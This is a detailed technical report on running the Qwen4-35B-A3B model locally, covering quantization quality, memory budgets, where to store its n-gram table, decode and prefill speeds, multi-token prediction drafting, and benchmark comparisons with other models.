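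A developer named Tech2wild made a second compressed version of Qwen4-35B-A3B, with results reported in RigBase's *2x RTX 3090* (2026). It stores the routed experts at four bits, the table at eight and the rest at 16. Top-1 agreement was 92.7%, lower than Unsloth's figure, though the two developers used different texts and perhaps different reference models. Tech2wild also measured an average prediction error of 0.979 on six fixed texts, compared with 0.987 for Qwen's own FP8 version (lower is better). Both models therefore gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 37%. The smaller version's tiny lead is probably chance, but the test shows that a model can disagree with its reference on one token in 14 and still predict text equally well.

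Tests on real tasks are more informative, and the best available ones are of an earlier model, Qwen3.8-27B. *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations* (Migdał, August 2026) compares several of Unsloth's quantized versions with the 55 GB original. Q4_K_M (17 GB) matched the original on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming work in a command-line environment. UD-IQ1_S (6.2 GB) scored about as well as random guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and did worse when it reasoned for longer.

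Unsloth reports about 72% top-1 agreement for a file of the same name and size. A compressed model can therefore agree with the original on almost three quarters of all tokens and still lose the ability to answer hard questions. Many tokens are easy to predict, such as the second half of a common word, and compressed models still get those right. The percentage is a poor measure of performance on the few tokens on which a chain of reasoning depends, so 95.2% agreement does not mean a 4.8% loss in ability.

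Migdał's results may not transfer exactly, because Qwen3.8-27B is a dense model and Qwen4-35B-A3B is a mixture of experts. In a mixture of experts, rounding errors in one layer can also change which experts the next router picks. But even Unsloth's smallest version keeps the n-gram table at 4.5 bits, which may protect some of the knowledge stored there. Four bits is a sensible starting point for most people, and the 1-bit versions are a poor choice for anything that requires reasoning.

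### Budgets from 12 to 128 GB

InsiderLLM's measurements on an RTX 3090 can be used to check a memory estimate. The first file of UD-Q4_K_M takes 22.0 GiB, and by the formula a cache for 32,768 tokens takes 0.64 GiB, for a total of 22.7 GiB. The measured peak was 22.5 GiB. The estimate is close even though it omits buffers, because llama.cpp had not loaded the MTP module and the memory this saved was about enough to hold them.

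When InsiderLLM moved the experts of all forty layers to host RAM, VRAM use fell from 22.3 to 3.5 GiB. Moving one layer's experts therefore frees about 0.47 GiB, enough to cache 24,000 more tokens. To fit the model on a 12 GB RTX 3060, InsiderLLM had to move the experts of 24 layers. At 0.47 GiB per layer, VRAM use should then be 11.0 GiB, and InsiderLLM measured 11.3 GiB.

The next table applies these figures to other machines, with the MTP module and vision encoder off. "4-bit" means UD-Q4_K_M. The calculations leave 1 GiB of memory free on each graphics card. The 64 and 128 GB machines have unified memory, which the processor and graphics unit share, as in Apple's computers, so a quarter of it is left for the operating system and other programs.

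| Machine | Weights | Longest context, 16-bit cache | Longest context, 8-bit cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 GB card | Smallest 1-bit version, all on the card | 95,000 | 185,000 |
| 12 GB card | 4-bit, all experts in host RAM | 380,000 | 740,000 |
| 24 GB card | 4-bit, all on the card | 50,000 | 95,000 |
| 24 GB card | Smallest 3-bit version, all on the card | 355,000 | 690,000 |
| 24 GB card | 4-bit, all experts in host RAM | 990,000 | 1,048,576 |
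| 32 GB card | 4-bit, all on the card | 455,000 | 885,000 |
| 64 GB unified memory | 4-bit, table on SSD | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
| 128 GB unified memory | 8-bit, table in memory | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

These figures are calculated, and only those for the 4-bit set-ups are based on measured VRAM use. If Qwen4-35B-A3B has one KV head instead of two, the right-hand column applies to a 16-bit cache. The 3090 measurements are weak evidence for one head. VRAM use rose by about 0.2 GiB between 8,192 and 32,768 tokens, whereas one head would add 0.25 GiB and two would add 0.48 GiB. But InsiderLLM used different programs for the two measurements, and the programs may reserve different amounts of working space.

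The 4-bit version also needs about 20 GB of host RAM if all experts are stored there, plus 11.5 GB if the table is too. On a PC with 32 GB of RAM, the table should stay on the SSD.

Unsloth's smallest 4-bit file takes 20.5 GB without the table or any cache, so the lower end of Aleinikov's 18 to 24 GB estimate for UD-IQ4_XS is too low. For devices with 18 GB, Unsloth's guide recommends the 3-bit version UD-IQ3_XXS and a short context.

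A 64 GB machine can also hold the 8-bit version, with room for about 520,000 tokens if the program leaves the table on the SSD. At 128 GB, even the uncompressed model would fit with a full-length cache, at 88.5 GiB in total, again if the table stays on the SSD.

### Servers reserve more

Server programs such as SGLang and vLLM handle several requests at once and set aside memory in advance, so they may offer much less context than the table shows.

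The SGLang recipe for the RTX 5090 uses third-party NVFP4 weights. According to 박정환, it moves the n-gram table to host RAM, requires about 25 GiB of host RAM, and limits the KV cache to 32,768 tokens. The table takes up about 19 GiB of that host RAM. The other weights take up about 25 of the card's 32 GiB, leaving about 7 GiB.

A cache for 32,768 tokens needs 0.64 GiB of that. By the method used for the budgets, the card would have room for around 310,000 tokens, more than nine times the recipe's limit. SGLang must reserve some of the difference as working memory, and the limit may also be conservative because the recipe was written when the model was only days old. Someone who needs a longer context on this card could try raising the limit, or use llama.cpp with a 4-bit GGUF file.

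RigBase's figures for Tech2wild's computer show a similar gap. The computer has two RTX 3090s, and vLLM splits the model between them, with 12.0 GiB of weights on each. The server can use up to 94% of the memory, which leaves about 21 GiB across the two cards after the weights are loaded. That space holds a cache of 386,103 tokens at 16 bits or 684,195 at eight. By the formula, the 16-bit cache should take only 7.6 GiB.

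This gap is more likely due to vLLM reserving much of the space for other purposes than to the model having four KV heads instead of two. Four heads would explain much of the gap, but would be hard to reconcile with the small rise in memory use on the single 3090.

Tech2wild ran the 8-bit cache with a context limit of 491,520 tokens and hid a fact in a 420,000-token text. The model found it in all three attempts. This is encouraging for 8-bit caches, but three attempts at the easiest kind of recall test can't rule out lower accuracy on harder questions.

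### Does it run on one consumer card?

凤凰网 reported on the day of the release that a quantized version runs smoothly on a single consumer graphics card. A 24 GB card has enough memory, since InsiderLLM fitted every layer of the 4-bit version on an RTX 3090 with 32,768 tokens of context. The computer needs another 11.5 GB of RAM or SSD space for the table. The model also runs on a 12 GB card, but with more than half of its experts in host RAM.

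The claim depends on compressed files made by people outside Qwen. 박정환 notes that on 6 December, Qwen's own collection contained only the BF16 and FP8 versions. Even without the table, the FP8 version takes up 37 GiB, more than an RTX 5090 can hold.

A 24 GB card holding the whole 4-bit model has room for roughly 50,000 to 100,000 tokens of context, at most a tenth of the advertised length. The longest text in the tests described here, 420,000 tokens, needed two 24 GB cards. 凤凰网 mentions the million-token context just before the claim that the model runs on a single card, so a reader could easily conclude that one card can handle the full context.

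In theory, a million-token context can run on one card. On a 24 GB card, the 8-bit cache takes 10.6 GiB and everything except the experts takes 3.5 GiB. That leaves room for the experts of 18 layers, and the experts of the other 22 would need about 10 GiB of host RAM. On a 32 GB card, the smallest 4-bit version and an 8-bit cache take 29.7 GiB together, so all the layers could stay on the card. Both set-ups leave little spare memory, so a program with larger buffers than llama.cpp used at 32,768 tokens could run out.

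### Which programs can run it

Hugging Face worked with Qwen so that several programs could run the model on the day of its release, but some had only provisional support. This was the position in the first days of December:

| Program | State of support | Relevance for memory |
|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | Supported, including MTP drafting | Version 1.1.1 reads the n-gram table from disk by default |
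| vLLM | In the development version and a special Docker image | Tech2wild's set-up reads the table from an SSD |
| SGLang | In a special Docker image and a code change awaiting approval | The RTX 5090 recipe keeps the table in host RAM |
| MLX | Partial, depending on the program | Compressed versions for Apple computers |

A Docker image packages a program with everything it needs to run. It lets people use the new model in vLLM or SGLang before regular releases support it. Both projects publish commands for running the model on a single graphics card, but those commands may change as the code does.

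MLX is Apple's machine-learning library for its own chips. Local Model Watch says the model card lists mlx-vlm, which handles both images and text, as a supported program. Support for the language model was still being added to the official version of mlx-lm, which handles only text. Apple users can also run the GGUF files in llama.cpp.

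## Speed measured on consumer cards, an Apple computer and a data-centre GPU

Compressed to four bits, Qwen4-35B-A3B generates about 127 tokens per second on a 24 GB RTX 3090. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reaches 173 on the same card. Both figures are for short texts. The new attention design should help most with long texts, but there are few measurements for those.

### Bartlett's test on two home computers

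Mark Bartlett of InsiderLLM ran both models on 4 December, using the same build of llama.cpp on two computers. One has the RTX 3090, and the other has a 12 GB RTX 3060 and 32 GB of host RAM. Before the first run, Bartlett wrote down 12 predictions, each with a range that would count as correct. Eight of the 12 were correct.

These are the results on the RTX 3090, in tokens per second with an empty context. "4-bit" means Unsloth's UD-Q4_K_M and "1-bit" its UD-IQ1_S.

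| Model and placement | Decode | Prefill | Peak VRAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 4-bit | 173.2 | 5,891 | 21.2 GiB |
| Qwen4, 4-bit, n-gram table in host RAM | 126.6 | 4,614 | 22.3 GiB |
| Qwen4, 4-bit, table on SSD | 123.5 | 3,585 | 22.3 GiB |
| Qwen4, 4-bit, table and all experts in host RAM | 41.6 | 610 | 3.5 GiB |

The RTX 3060 generated 33.7 tokens per second with the experts of 24 layers in host RAM, compared with 39.4 for Qwen3.6 at the same setting. The card processed a 2,343-token prompt at 403 tokens per second, so a user would wait about six seconds for the answer to start.

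Moving all the experts off the 3090 freed 18.8 GiB. Each token uses 1/32 of the experts, or about 0.6 GB, and the move added 16 milliseconds per token. That corresponds to reading about 39 GB per second, a plausible speed for ordinary desktop memory.

### Why it is slower than Qwen3.6

On the 3090, a token takes 7.9 milliseconds with Qwen4 and 5.8 with Qwen3.6. To account for such differences, *Your GPU Is Mostly Waiting* (Bartlett, 2026) offers the rule of thumb that decode speed is roughly memory bandwidth divided by the bytes read per token. This rule works well for dense models. A 27-billion-parameter model with about 17 GB of weights generates 44 tokens per second on a 3090, using around three quarters of the card's rated bandwidth of 936 GB per second.

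The rule works less well for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 2.95 billion active weights, or about 1.9 GB at five bits each. The card could read them in 2 milliseconds, a third of the time it takes to generate a token. The rest of the time probably goes to starting and coordinating many small calculations.

Qwen4's gated residual adds about 0.34 billion weights that must be read for each token. Even at 16 bits each, reading them would take 0.7 milliseconds, a third of the gap between the two models. Most of the slowdown must therefore come from the additional operations, such as combining and updating four branches in each of eighty blocks, or from inefficient code. The 1-bit version's main file is less than half the size of the 4-bit one, but it generates 138.8 tokens per second, only 10% more, which also suggests that reading weights is not the main limit on speed.

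Improvements to llama.cpp could narrow the gap, because it had supported the model for only two days when Bartlett tested it. Its speed can change a lot between builds. The Stack Sentinel's *llama.cpp performance by build* (2026) compared three builds on one card with another model. Prefill speed for a 512-token prompt doubled from 872 to 1,751 tokens per second, while the other five workloads showed no clear change.

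### The table on an SSD

Moving the n-gram table from host RAM to the SSD reduces decode speed by 2% and prefill speed by 22%, although the model reads sixteen rows per token in both phases. Prefill slows more because it spends so little time on each token.

| | Decode | Prefill |
|---|---|---|
| Time per token with the table in host RAM | 7.90 ms | 0.217 ms |
| Extra time per token with the table on SSD | 0.20 ms | 0.062 ms |
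| Rows needed per second with the table on SSD | About 2,000 | About 57,000 |

The extra time per token is shorter in prefill, probably because the SSD can handle many reads at once. But prefill takes much less time per token to begin with, so the extra time slows it proportionally more.

Software could hide much of this delay by fetching the rows during layer 1, as Kellogg describes for vLLM. In decode, one of the forty layers takes about 0.2 milliseconds, as long as the whole SSD delay. In prefill, layer 1 is too short to cover the reads, but the entire prompt is available in advance, so the software could read the rows for the next piece while the card processes the current one.

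On the RTX 3060 computer, the SSD was the better place for the table. In a separate run with the table in host RAM, decode started at 7.1 tokens per second and stayed below the 24.7 reached with the table on the SSD. *Qwen 4's hidden 11.5 GB, and where to put it* (Bartlett, 2026) explains that loading the table into RAM pushed parts of the model out of the page cache, the spare memory in which the operating system keeps recently used files. The computer then had to read those parts from disk again. The predictions did not include this result. A computer with 64 GB of RAM would probably not have the problem.

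Unsloth's desktop app automatically keeps the table in RAM if there is enough and on the SSD otherwise. With llama.cpp, users who choose the location themselves also need the option `-lzm off`. Without it, version 1.1.1 reads the table from disk regardless of their choice and gives no warning. This spoiled Bartlett's first run on the 3090.

### The collapse when the table is on the card

The table and the 4-bit model together exceed 24 GB, so Bartlett used the 1-bit version to test the table in the card's own memory. The predicted change was a few percent at most.

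| Location of the table, 1-bit version | Tokens per second in decode |
|---|---|
| Host RAM | 138.8 |
| SSD | 135.5 |
| Graphics card | 2.25 |

Graphics memory is the fastest of the three, so the hardware can't explain the result. Bartlett's best guess is that this llama.cpp build has no code for looking up rows in the table's compressed format on an NVIDIA card, so it copies the table back to the processor on every pass and does the lookup there.

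The delay that Bartlett measured fits this explanation, because copying the whole table for every token would take about as long. At 2.25 tokens per second, each token takes 444 milliseconds, which is 437 more than with the table in host RAM. Copying the 11.52 GB table in 437 milliseconds requires about 26 GB per second. The computer connects its card by PCIe 4.0, which has a theoretical limit of about 32 GB per second with the usual sixteen lanes and is somewhat slower in practice.

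If so, the collapse is a software fault. The card can fetch sixteen rows from its own memory, and developers could add the missing lookup code. A user could test this explanation by storing the table in a format the build supports. Fixing the fault would help little on a small card, though, because the table already works almost as fast from the SSD, and in the card's memory it would take up 11.5 GB that could hold weights or context.

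### How multi-token prediction drafts and checks

The draft-and-check method of multi-token prediction (MTP) is a form of speculative decoding. Suppose the text so far is "The meeting moved to" and the MTP module drafts three tokens at a time.

1. The MTP module takes the main model's internal vector for the latest position and drafts "Thursday". It then uses its own output to draft "at" and "noon".
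2. The main model processes "to" and the three drafts in one pass, as it would a short prompt. This gives its own prediction after each of the four tokens.
3. The software compares the drafts with these predictions from left to right. The main model also predicts "Thursday" and "at", but then "three" instead of "noon".
4. The software keeps the two matching drafts and adds "three", so one pass has produced three tokens. If all three drafts had matched, the main model's prediction after "noon" would have been a fourth.
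5. It removes the rejected token from the KV cache, restores the Gated DeltaNet memories to the last correct position, and starts again.

Drafting does not change the text, because every token in it is one that the main model would have chosen. A program that samples tokens according to their probabilities needs a different rule to preserve those probabilities. The usual rule accepts a drafted token with probability p/q, where p is the main model's probability for that token and q is the module's, or always if p is larger. After a rejection, the program picks only among tokens to which the main model gives more probability than the module does.

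For example, the main model might give "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40% at some position, while the module gives them 90% and 10%. The module drafts "yes" in 90% of cases, and the software accepts two thirds of those drafts, so the output is "yes" in 60% of cases. In another 30% of cases, the software rejects the "yes" draft and writes "no". Adding the 10% of cases in which the module drafted "no" gives the main model's 40%.

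Drafting can save time because reading weights from memory takes longer than calculating with them. According to vLLM (2026), drafting allows several tokens to be committed after one pass of the main model. But a pass that checks drafts takes longer than an ordinary one, and running the drafting module also takes time, so the gain depends on how many drafted tokens the main model accepts.

### Faster on some computers, slower on others

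Sources report very different effects for Qwen4-35B-A3B.

| Computer | Text and number of drafts | Speed with MTP, relative to speed without |
|---|---|---|
| One RTX 3090, llama.cpp | Several server runs | 0.82 to 0.98 |
| Apple M5, 4-bit version | One overall figure | 1.22 |
| Two RTX 3090s, vLLM | Mixed prompts, one draft | 1.45 |
| L40S, vLLM | Chinese articles, one draft | 1.20 |
| L40S, vLLM | Python code, two drafts | 1.65 |
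| RTX PRO 6000, vLLM | Chinese articles, three drafts | 1.03 |
| RTX PRO 6000, vLLM | Python code, three drafts | 1.48 |

The Apple figure comes from oaoage's summary of the launch post by merve and Yakefu. It is a percentage with no absolute speed, so it doesn't show whether an M5 is faster or slower than a 3090. RigBase gives the results for Tech2wild's computer with two 3090s. The last four rows come from *繁體中文跑 Qwen4，MTP 別照官方設 3* (chingyen, 2026), which reports one run per setting of Qwen's FP8 version on two professional cards with 48 and 96 GB of memory. The machines came from a rental firm that also publishes the full results.

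Speed depends partly on the text, since the main model accepts more drafts for code, which is more predictable than prose. Dividing tokens per second by the average number of tokens per pass in RigBase's figures for the two 3090s gives passes per second, which separates this effect from the time each pass takes. DFlash2, in the last two rows, is a separate small model that drafts seven tokens at once.

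| Drafting method | Text | Tokens per pass | Passes per second | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fixed length of 512 tokens | 1 | 118 | 118 |
| MTP, one draft | Prose | 1.66 | 99 | 164 |
| MTP, one draft | Code | 1.89 | 99 | 187 |
| DFlash2, seven drafts | Prose | 2.04 | 76 | 156 |
| DFlash2, seven drafts | Code | 4.40 | 75 | 330 |

The text hardly affects the number of passes per second. A pass with one MTP draft takes about 20% longer than a pass without, so on this computer MTP speeds up generation if the main model accepts more than 20% of the drafts. Despite its longer passes, DFlash2 speeds up generation for code, but not for prose. It also needs a modified vLLM, and its publisher gives no licence for it.

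Each additional draft helps less because a draft counts only if all those before it were correct. If each has a 66% chance of being right, the main model accepts the first in 66% of cases, the second in 44% and the third in 29%. This is why chingyen found one draft best for Chinese and English articles, although Qwen's example command for vLLM uses three. On the RTX PRO 6000, passes with three drafts took almost 1.9 times as long as ordinary ones. They yielded about 1.9 tokens each for Chinese text, so drafting barely increased speed there, but 2.8 for code.

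In Bartlett's runs, the main model accepted 33 to 45% of the drafts. That is above vLLM's 20% threshold for a gain, but llama.cpp got slower. Checking drafts adds more work in a mixture of experts than in a dense model, because each drafted token may need different experts. Two tokens routed independently use about 16 experts per layer instead of eight. The module must also score the whole vocabulary for every draft, which takes about half a billion weights. Together these raise the weights read in a pass with one draft from about 3.3 to 4.8 billion, or by 47%. If running time depended only on the weights read, drafting would break even at 47% acceptance, slightly more than Bartlett measured.

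This estimate is pessimistic because neighbouring tokens often share experts, and much of the time in each pass is spent on work that doesn't grow with the number of tokens. Tech2wild's computer does a particularly large amount of this work because its two cards must exchange results in every layer. Without drafting, it produced 118 tokens per second, compared with 127 on Bartlett's single card. It therefore had more to gain from producing several tokens per pass.

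The results on two 3090s show that this type of card can benefit from MTP, so the loss on a single card is more likely due to how llama.cpp checks drafts for this kind of model. *Tested every llama.cpp speculative-decode mode on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B + RTX 3090*, an earlier test, supports this. None of its 19 configurations beat the normal speed of 139.9 tokens per second. Some were much slower even though the main model accepted every draft, so wrong guesses can't have been the cause. By contrast, Bartlett reports that MTP raised the speed of a dense model on a 3090 from 38.3 to more than 61 tokens per second.

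Bartlett repeated the Qwen4 test on a newer llama.cpp build, and MTP still didn't help. Owners of a single 3090 can leave MTP off, since llama.cpp loads the module only on request. The Apple result shouldn't determine whether they use it, nor should Bartlett's result determine that for someone with an M5.

### Many requests at once

An H200 data-centre GPU generates about 330 tokens per second for one request with vLLM and MTP, according to oaoage. With 64 simultaneous requests, the total rises to about 2,660 tokens per second. Each user gets about 42, roughly a third of the speed a single user gets on a 3090.

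Total throughput grows only eightfold with 64 times as many requests, partly because different tokens use different experts. One token uses eight of a layer's 256 routed experts, but 64 tokens that choose independently use about 222. A pass then reads about 30 billion weights instead of 3.3 billion, or nine times as many. The number of tokens produced per weight read therefore rises about sevenfold, which is close to the measured gain, although this estimate ignores drafting.

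Both H200 figures include MTP, so they don't show how much it contributed. SemiAnalysis' *Qwen 3.5 397B-A17B · Speculative Decoding* compares results with and without MTP for an older, much larger Qwen model on the same type of card. At 55 tokens per second per user, MTP raised each card's total throughput from 342 to 549 tokens per second and cut the cost per million tokens from $1.14 to $0.71.

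On a card with less memory, MTP can slow down a shared server. chingyen found that three drafts reduced the L40S's room for cached text from 251,845 tokens to 59,971, because the module and its buffers take up memory. The card could work on only three requests at a time instead of 33. With eight requests, total output was 211 tokens per second, compared with 451 without MTP. The RTX PRO 6000, which has twice the memory, still gained 11% from one draft with 64 requests.

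### From 8,000 tokens to a million

Bartlett also measured decode on the 3090 with 4,096 and 8,192 tokens already in the context.

| Tokens in the context | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 126.6 | 173.2 |
| 4,096 | 122.0 | 170.4 |
| 8,192 | 120.7 | 166.8 |

If the time per token kept growing at the average rate between the first and last rows, Qwen4 would slow to 17 tokens per second at a million tokens of context, and Qwen3.6 to 29. The Qwen3.6 figure is a reasonable guess for a card that could hold the whole cache, since reading all 20 GiB of it for every token would take the 3090 at least 23 milliseconds.

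The extrapolation is misleading for Qwen4 because, beyond 2,051 tokens, only the indexer's work keeps growing in the model's Qwen Sparse Attention (QSA) layers. This change is visible in the measurements, where the first 4,096 tokens add 0.30 milliseconds to the time per token and the next 4,096 add only 0.09. A test at 8,000 tokens includes most of the fixed overhead of selecting tokens but almost none of the benefit at long lengths.

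The longest measurement confirms that decode slows much less. chingyen gave the model a million tokens of Python code on one RTX PRO 6000 and measured 164.8 tokens per second, compared with 167.8 for short prompts without MTP. The true slowdown may be somewhat more than this 2%, because these are single runs with different texts. Reading the indexer's keys alone should take 0.2 to 0.4 milliseconds per token on that card, but the measured difference is only 0.1. Even so, the slowdown was far smaller than the drop to 17 tokens per second.

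Qwen3.6 slows down at much shorter contexts. On an Apple M2 Ultra, it generated 94 to 101 tokens per second with short contexts and 72.9 at 64,000 tokens, according to RigBase's *Apple M2 Ultra 60-core 64GB (oMLX, MLX 4-bit)* (2026). This contrast is expected from QSA's design, but the two results don't measure its advantage exactly because the computers and programs differ.

Prefill is the larger obstacle at a million tokens. The RTX PRO 6000 took 58.2 seconds to produce the first token of the answer, processing the prompt at more than 17,000 tokens per second. Tech2wild's two 3090s took 63.2 seconds for the 420,000-token recall test, or about 6,600 tokens per second. They processed a 9,100-token prompt at about 8,300 tokens per second, so prefill was only a fifth slower on the longer prompt, although that test used a more compressed cache.

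Bartlett's measurements are too short to predict such times. On one 3090, prefill speed fell from 4,614 to 4,125 tokens per second over the first 8,192 tokens. A million tokens would take under four minutes at the starting speed, but more than half an hour if the time per token kept growing at the same rate.

Running the 4-bit version with a context that long on a 24 GB card requires moving many or all of the experts to host RAM. With all the experts there, prefill ran at about 670 tokens per second even at 8,192 tokens. At that speed, a million tokens would take 26 minutes. Processing the prompt in larger pieces might shorten this, because the hardware would fetch the experts less often.

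If the software saves the processed prompt, someone with several questions about the same document has to wait for processing only the first time. In chingyen's test, the answer to another question about the same million tokens began after 0.67 seconds.

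## Benchmark results against larger and older models

Qwen4-35B-A3B scored higher than Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on six of the twelve benchmarks Qwen chose to list and lower on the other six. This is a strong result against a model that has 125 billion main parameters and uses 6 billion per token. But Artificial Analysis rates Flash-Next higher overall, and the smaller model scores far lower on one coding test.

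### The twelve tests

The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (*35B！阿里Qwen4开源首发*, 2026) and 凤凰网 report how the two models compare on nine of the tests and give exact scores for some.

| Test | What the model has to do | Qwen4-35B-A3B | Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Software engineering tasks | 61.8 | 58.7 |
| NL2Repo | Build a whole code repository from a description | 51.7 | Lower |
| HealthBench Professional | Medical reasoning | 47.4 | 34.8 |
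| AutomationBench-AA | Automate tasks | Higher | Lower |
| VideoIndex | Answer questions about videos | Higher | Lower |
| FrontierCode-AA 2.0 | Software engineering tasks | 16.1 | 27.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | Work through a command line | Lower | Higher |
| APEX Agents v1.1 | Professional work as an agent | Lower | Higher |
| GPQA | Difficult science questions | Lower | Higher |

The other three include a chart test and AA-Briefcase v1.1, which covers professional work. 智东西 praises the chart result along with the automation and video results, so the chart test is probably the sixth win. AA-Briefcase and the remaining test would then be losses.

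Four of the scores come from evaluations by Artificial Analysis rather than Qwen, according to Le Fil IA's *Alibaba publie Qwen4-35B-A3B, modèle à poids ouverts de 35 milliards de paramètres* (2026). Three of the test names contain the letters "AA", which supports this. APEX Agents is a test by Mercor, a company that hires professionals to write tasks for AI models. Outside scores are harder for a developer to influence, but Qwen still chose which twelve tests to show.

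Reports seem to disagree on how many tests the model won. Le Fil IA lists eight tests, with five losses to Flash-Next and wins on all eight against Qwen3.8-27B, an older dense model. 智东西 lists twelve, with six losses to Flash-Next and ten wins over Qwen3.8-27B. Both can be right if the eight tests are a selection from the twelve. The other four would then include one loss and three wins against Flash-Next, as well as both tests on which the model failed to beat Qwen3.8-27B. The shorter list makes the new model look worse against Flash-Next and better against Qwen3.8-27B.

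### How large a gap has to be

A win by three points counts as much in such a tally as a win by thirteen. If every task is simply passed or failed, the standard error of the difference between two models is

√((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and n is the number of tasks. For the DeepSWE scores of 61.8 and 58.7, a test with 100 tasks would have a standard error of 6.9 points, more than twice the gap. It would take about 2,000 tasks for the gap to reach two standard errors. For the 11-point gap on FrontierCode-AA, about 110 would be enough. The true error is somewhat smaller, since both models attempt the same tasks, but the lead on DeepSWE could easily be chance and the deficit on FrontierCode-AA is much less likely to be.

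The DeepSWE score also looks surprisingly high next to much larger models. Forkast reports 56.6 for "Qwen 3.8" (apparently the flagship with 2.4 trillion parameters), 70.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 73.0 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. At face value, these figures mean that Qwen4-35B-A3B, which runs on a home computer, outscores Alibaba's August flagship.

Part of the explanation may be the harness, the software that gives the model its tools and sets its time and token limits. Forkast warns that on another test, PaperBench, Qwen used different limits than the American models did. A model given twice as long per bug may well fix more bugs, so the same weights can score several points higher or lower in a different harness.

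### Is it comparable to Flash-Next?

Hugging Face's launch post, as quoted by らぼまる, calls the model "comparable to the much larger Qwen 3.8 Flash Next" and better on some tasks. The six wins support the claim that it is better on some tasks, but "comparable" is generous, judging by Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one score. The index scores for the two Qwen models come from 박정환, who gives them with decimals, and the others come from 智东西.

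| Model | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 28.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 28 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 26 |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 24.7 |
| Ling-3.2-air, 124 billion parameters | 23 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | About 20 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | About 20 |
| Nanbeige4.3-33B | About 20 |

Qwen4-35B-A3B's scores are a little over halfway from Qwen3.8-27B's to Flash-Next's, which is a large improvement for someone whose computer can't hold Flash-Next. Based on the table, someone who already runs Flash-Next would only have reason to switch for speed, lower memory use, or tasks on which the smaller model did better, such as medical questions.

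According to 智东西, the new model has the highest index score of any model with fewer than 150 billion total parameters and fewer than 5 billion active. Flash-Next is outside this group because it has at least 5 billion active parameters. Its 125 billion main parameters are under the total limit, but counting its n-gram table would put it over, since that table has twice as many rows as the new model's and probably adds about 41 billion parameters.

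### Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling 2 Mini

Many developers who run models at home had been using Qwen3.8-27B, a dense model, and some had hoped for a Qwen4 model of the same size. Qwen4-35B-A3B uses about a ninth as many parameters per token as Qwen3.8-27B but scored higher on ten of the twelve tests. However, it needs more storage. A typical 4-bit download is 35 GB, compared with 17 GB for Qwen3.8-27B.

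Artificial Analysis also measured the cost of running the models through an API. 智东西 reports that Qwen4-35B-A3B cost $0.55 per task, about a sixth as much as Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen claims in the model card, cited by 박정환, that the new generation needs fewer rounds of interaction and less thinking per task. The lower cost doesn't confirm this, because it could come entirely from a lower price per token.

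The figure does show how long the tasks are. Qwen's cloud service charges $0.36 per million output tokens, so $0.55 pays for about 1.5 million tokens, or more if many of them are input, which is cheaper. A home user pays no such fee, but at the 127 tokens per second that InsiderLLM measured on an RTX 3090, generating 100,000 tokens takes about 13 minutes.

Inkling 2 Mini is the closest rival in size and age. Thinking Machines Lab released it on 21 November, less than two weeks before Qwen4-35B-A3B. Qwen reports eleven wins and a tie against Inkling 2 Mini. Artificial Analysis found that Qwen's model led by about five index points and cost slightly less per task, $0.55 against $0.59. That lead is better evidence for the ranking than the eleven wins because Qwen didn't choose the tests in the index.

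### Effort settings

The model can write out a chain of reasoning before it answers, and the effort setting controls how much it writes. oaoage lists four settings: xhigh, high, low and off. TrustList takes the same four from the model card. TechNode describes four levels plus the option to disable reasoning, probably because it counted "off" twice.

Artificial Analysis measured the index score of 24.7 at xhigh, the highest effort setting. Hugging Face's Transformers library defaults to high, so people who keep the default are not running the model as it was tested. 智东西 and 凤凰网 quote Qwen's own scores without giving the effort setting. A home test at low effort could fall well short of those scores even if the model files are fine.

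More effort means a longer wait. At 127 tokens per second, 30,000 tokens of reasoning take about four minutes. But low effort can also take longer in the end, because failed answers have to be repeated. If attempts are independent, the average number of tokens per correct answer is

tokens per attempt / success rate

Suppose a programming task takes 3,000 tokens at low effort and 6,000 at high effort, and high effort succeeds 90% of the time. High effort then uses an average of 6,667 tokens per correct answer. Low effort uses only 3,750 if it succeeds 80% of the time, but 7,500 if it succeeds 40% of the time. The two are equal when low effort succeeds 45% of the time, half the rate of high effort, because each low-effort attempt uses half as many tokens.

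The calculation assumes that someone notices each failure without extra work. That is realistic when a program's tests run automatically, but much less so when a person has to check a contract summary against the original. Repeated attempts may also fail for the same reason. In agent work, a failed step can leave a wrong edit that the model must find and undo before trying again. Low effort is therefore best for tasks the model nearly always gets right, such as reformatting a list.

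### What the scores reveal about the architecture

Qwen4-35B-A3B beats Flash-Next by 12.6 points on HealthBench Professional with half the active parameters. Flash-Next already has the new design, so the architecture probably doesn't explain the difference.

Training is the most likely explanation. TechNode reports that Alibaba emphasised sustained knowledge work and code with visual results, such as websites, 3D models and games. Three more months of training work could easily outweigh the difference in size on the tasks the team concentrated on, while the smaller model would still score lower on others.

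智东西 tested the model's visual coding with two requests. The first was for a 3D animation of a pelican on a bicycle. The model wrote a web page with convincing depth in the background, but the pelican and bicycle looked like flat drawings. For the second, it turned a news photograph of Nvidia's chief executive surrounded by reporters into a simplified cartoon animation with the right layout. These were single attempts with no older model for comparison, so they don't show how much the model has improved.

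Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is the natural comparison for the architecture because it has the same nominal size but lacks the new parts. Older scores can mislead, though. Dataconomy's *Qwen3.5 35B A3B (Non-reasoning)* gives that model an Intelligence Index of 30.7 in March 2026, six points more than Qwen4-35B-A3B has now. Artificial Analysis almost certainly used an earlier version of the index with easier tests, because otherwise a model two generations old, with reasoning switched off, would be ahead of Flash-Next.

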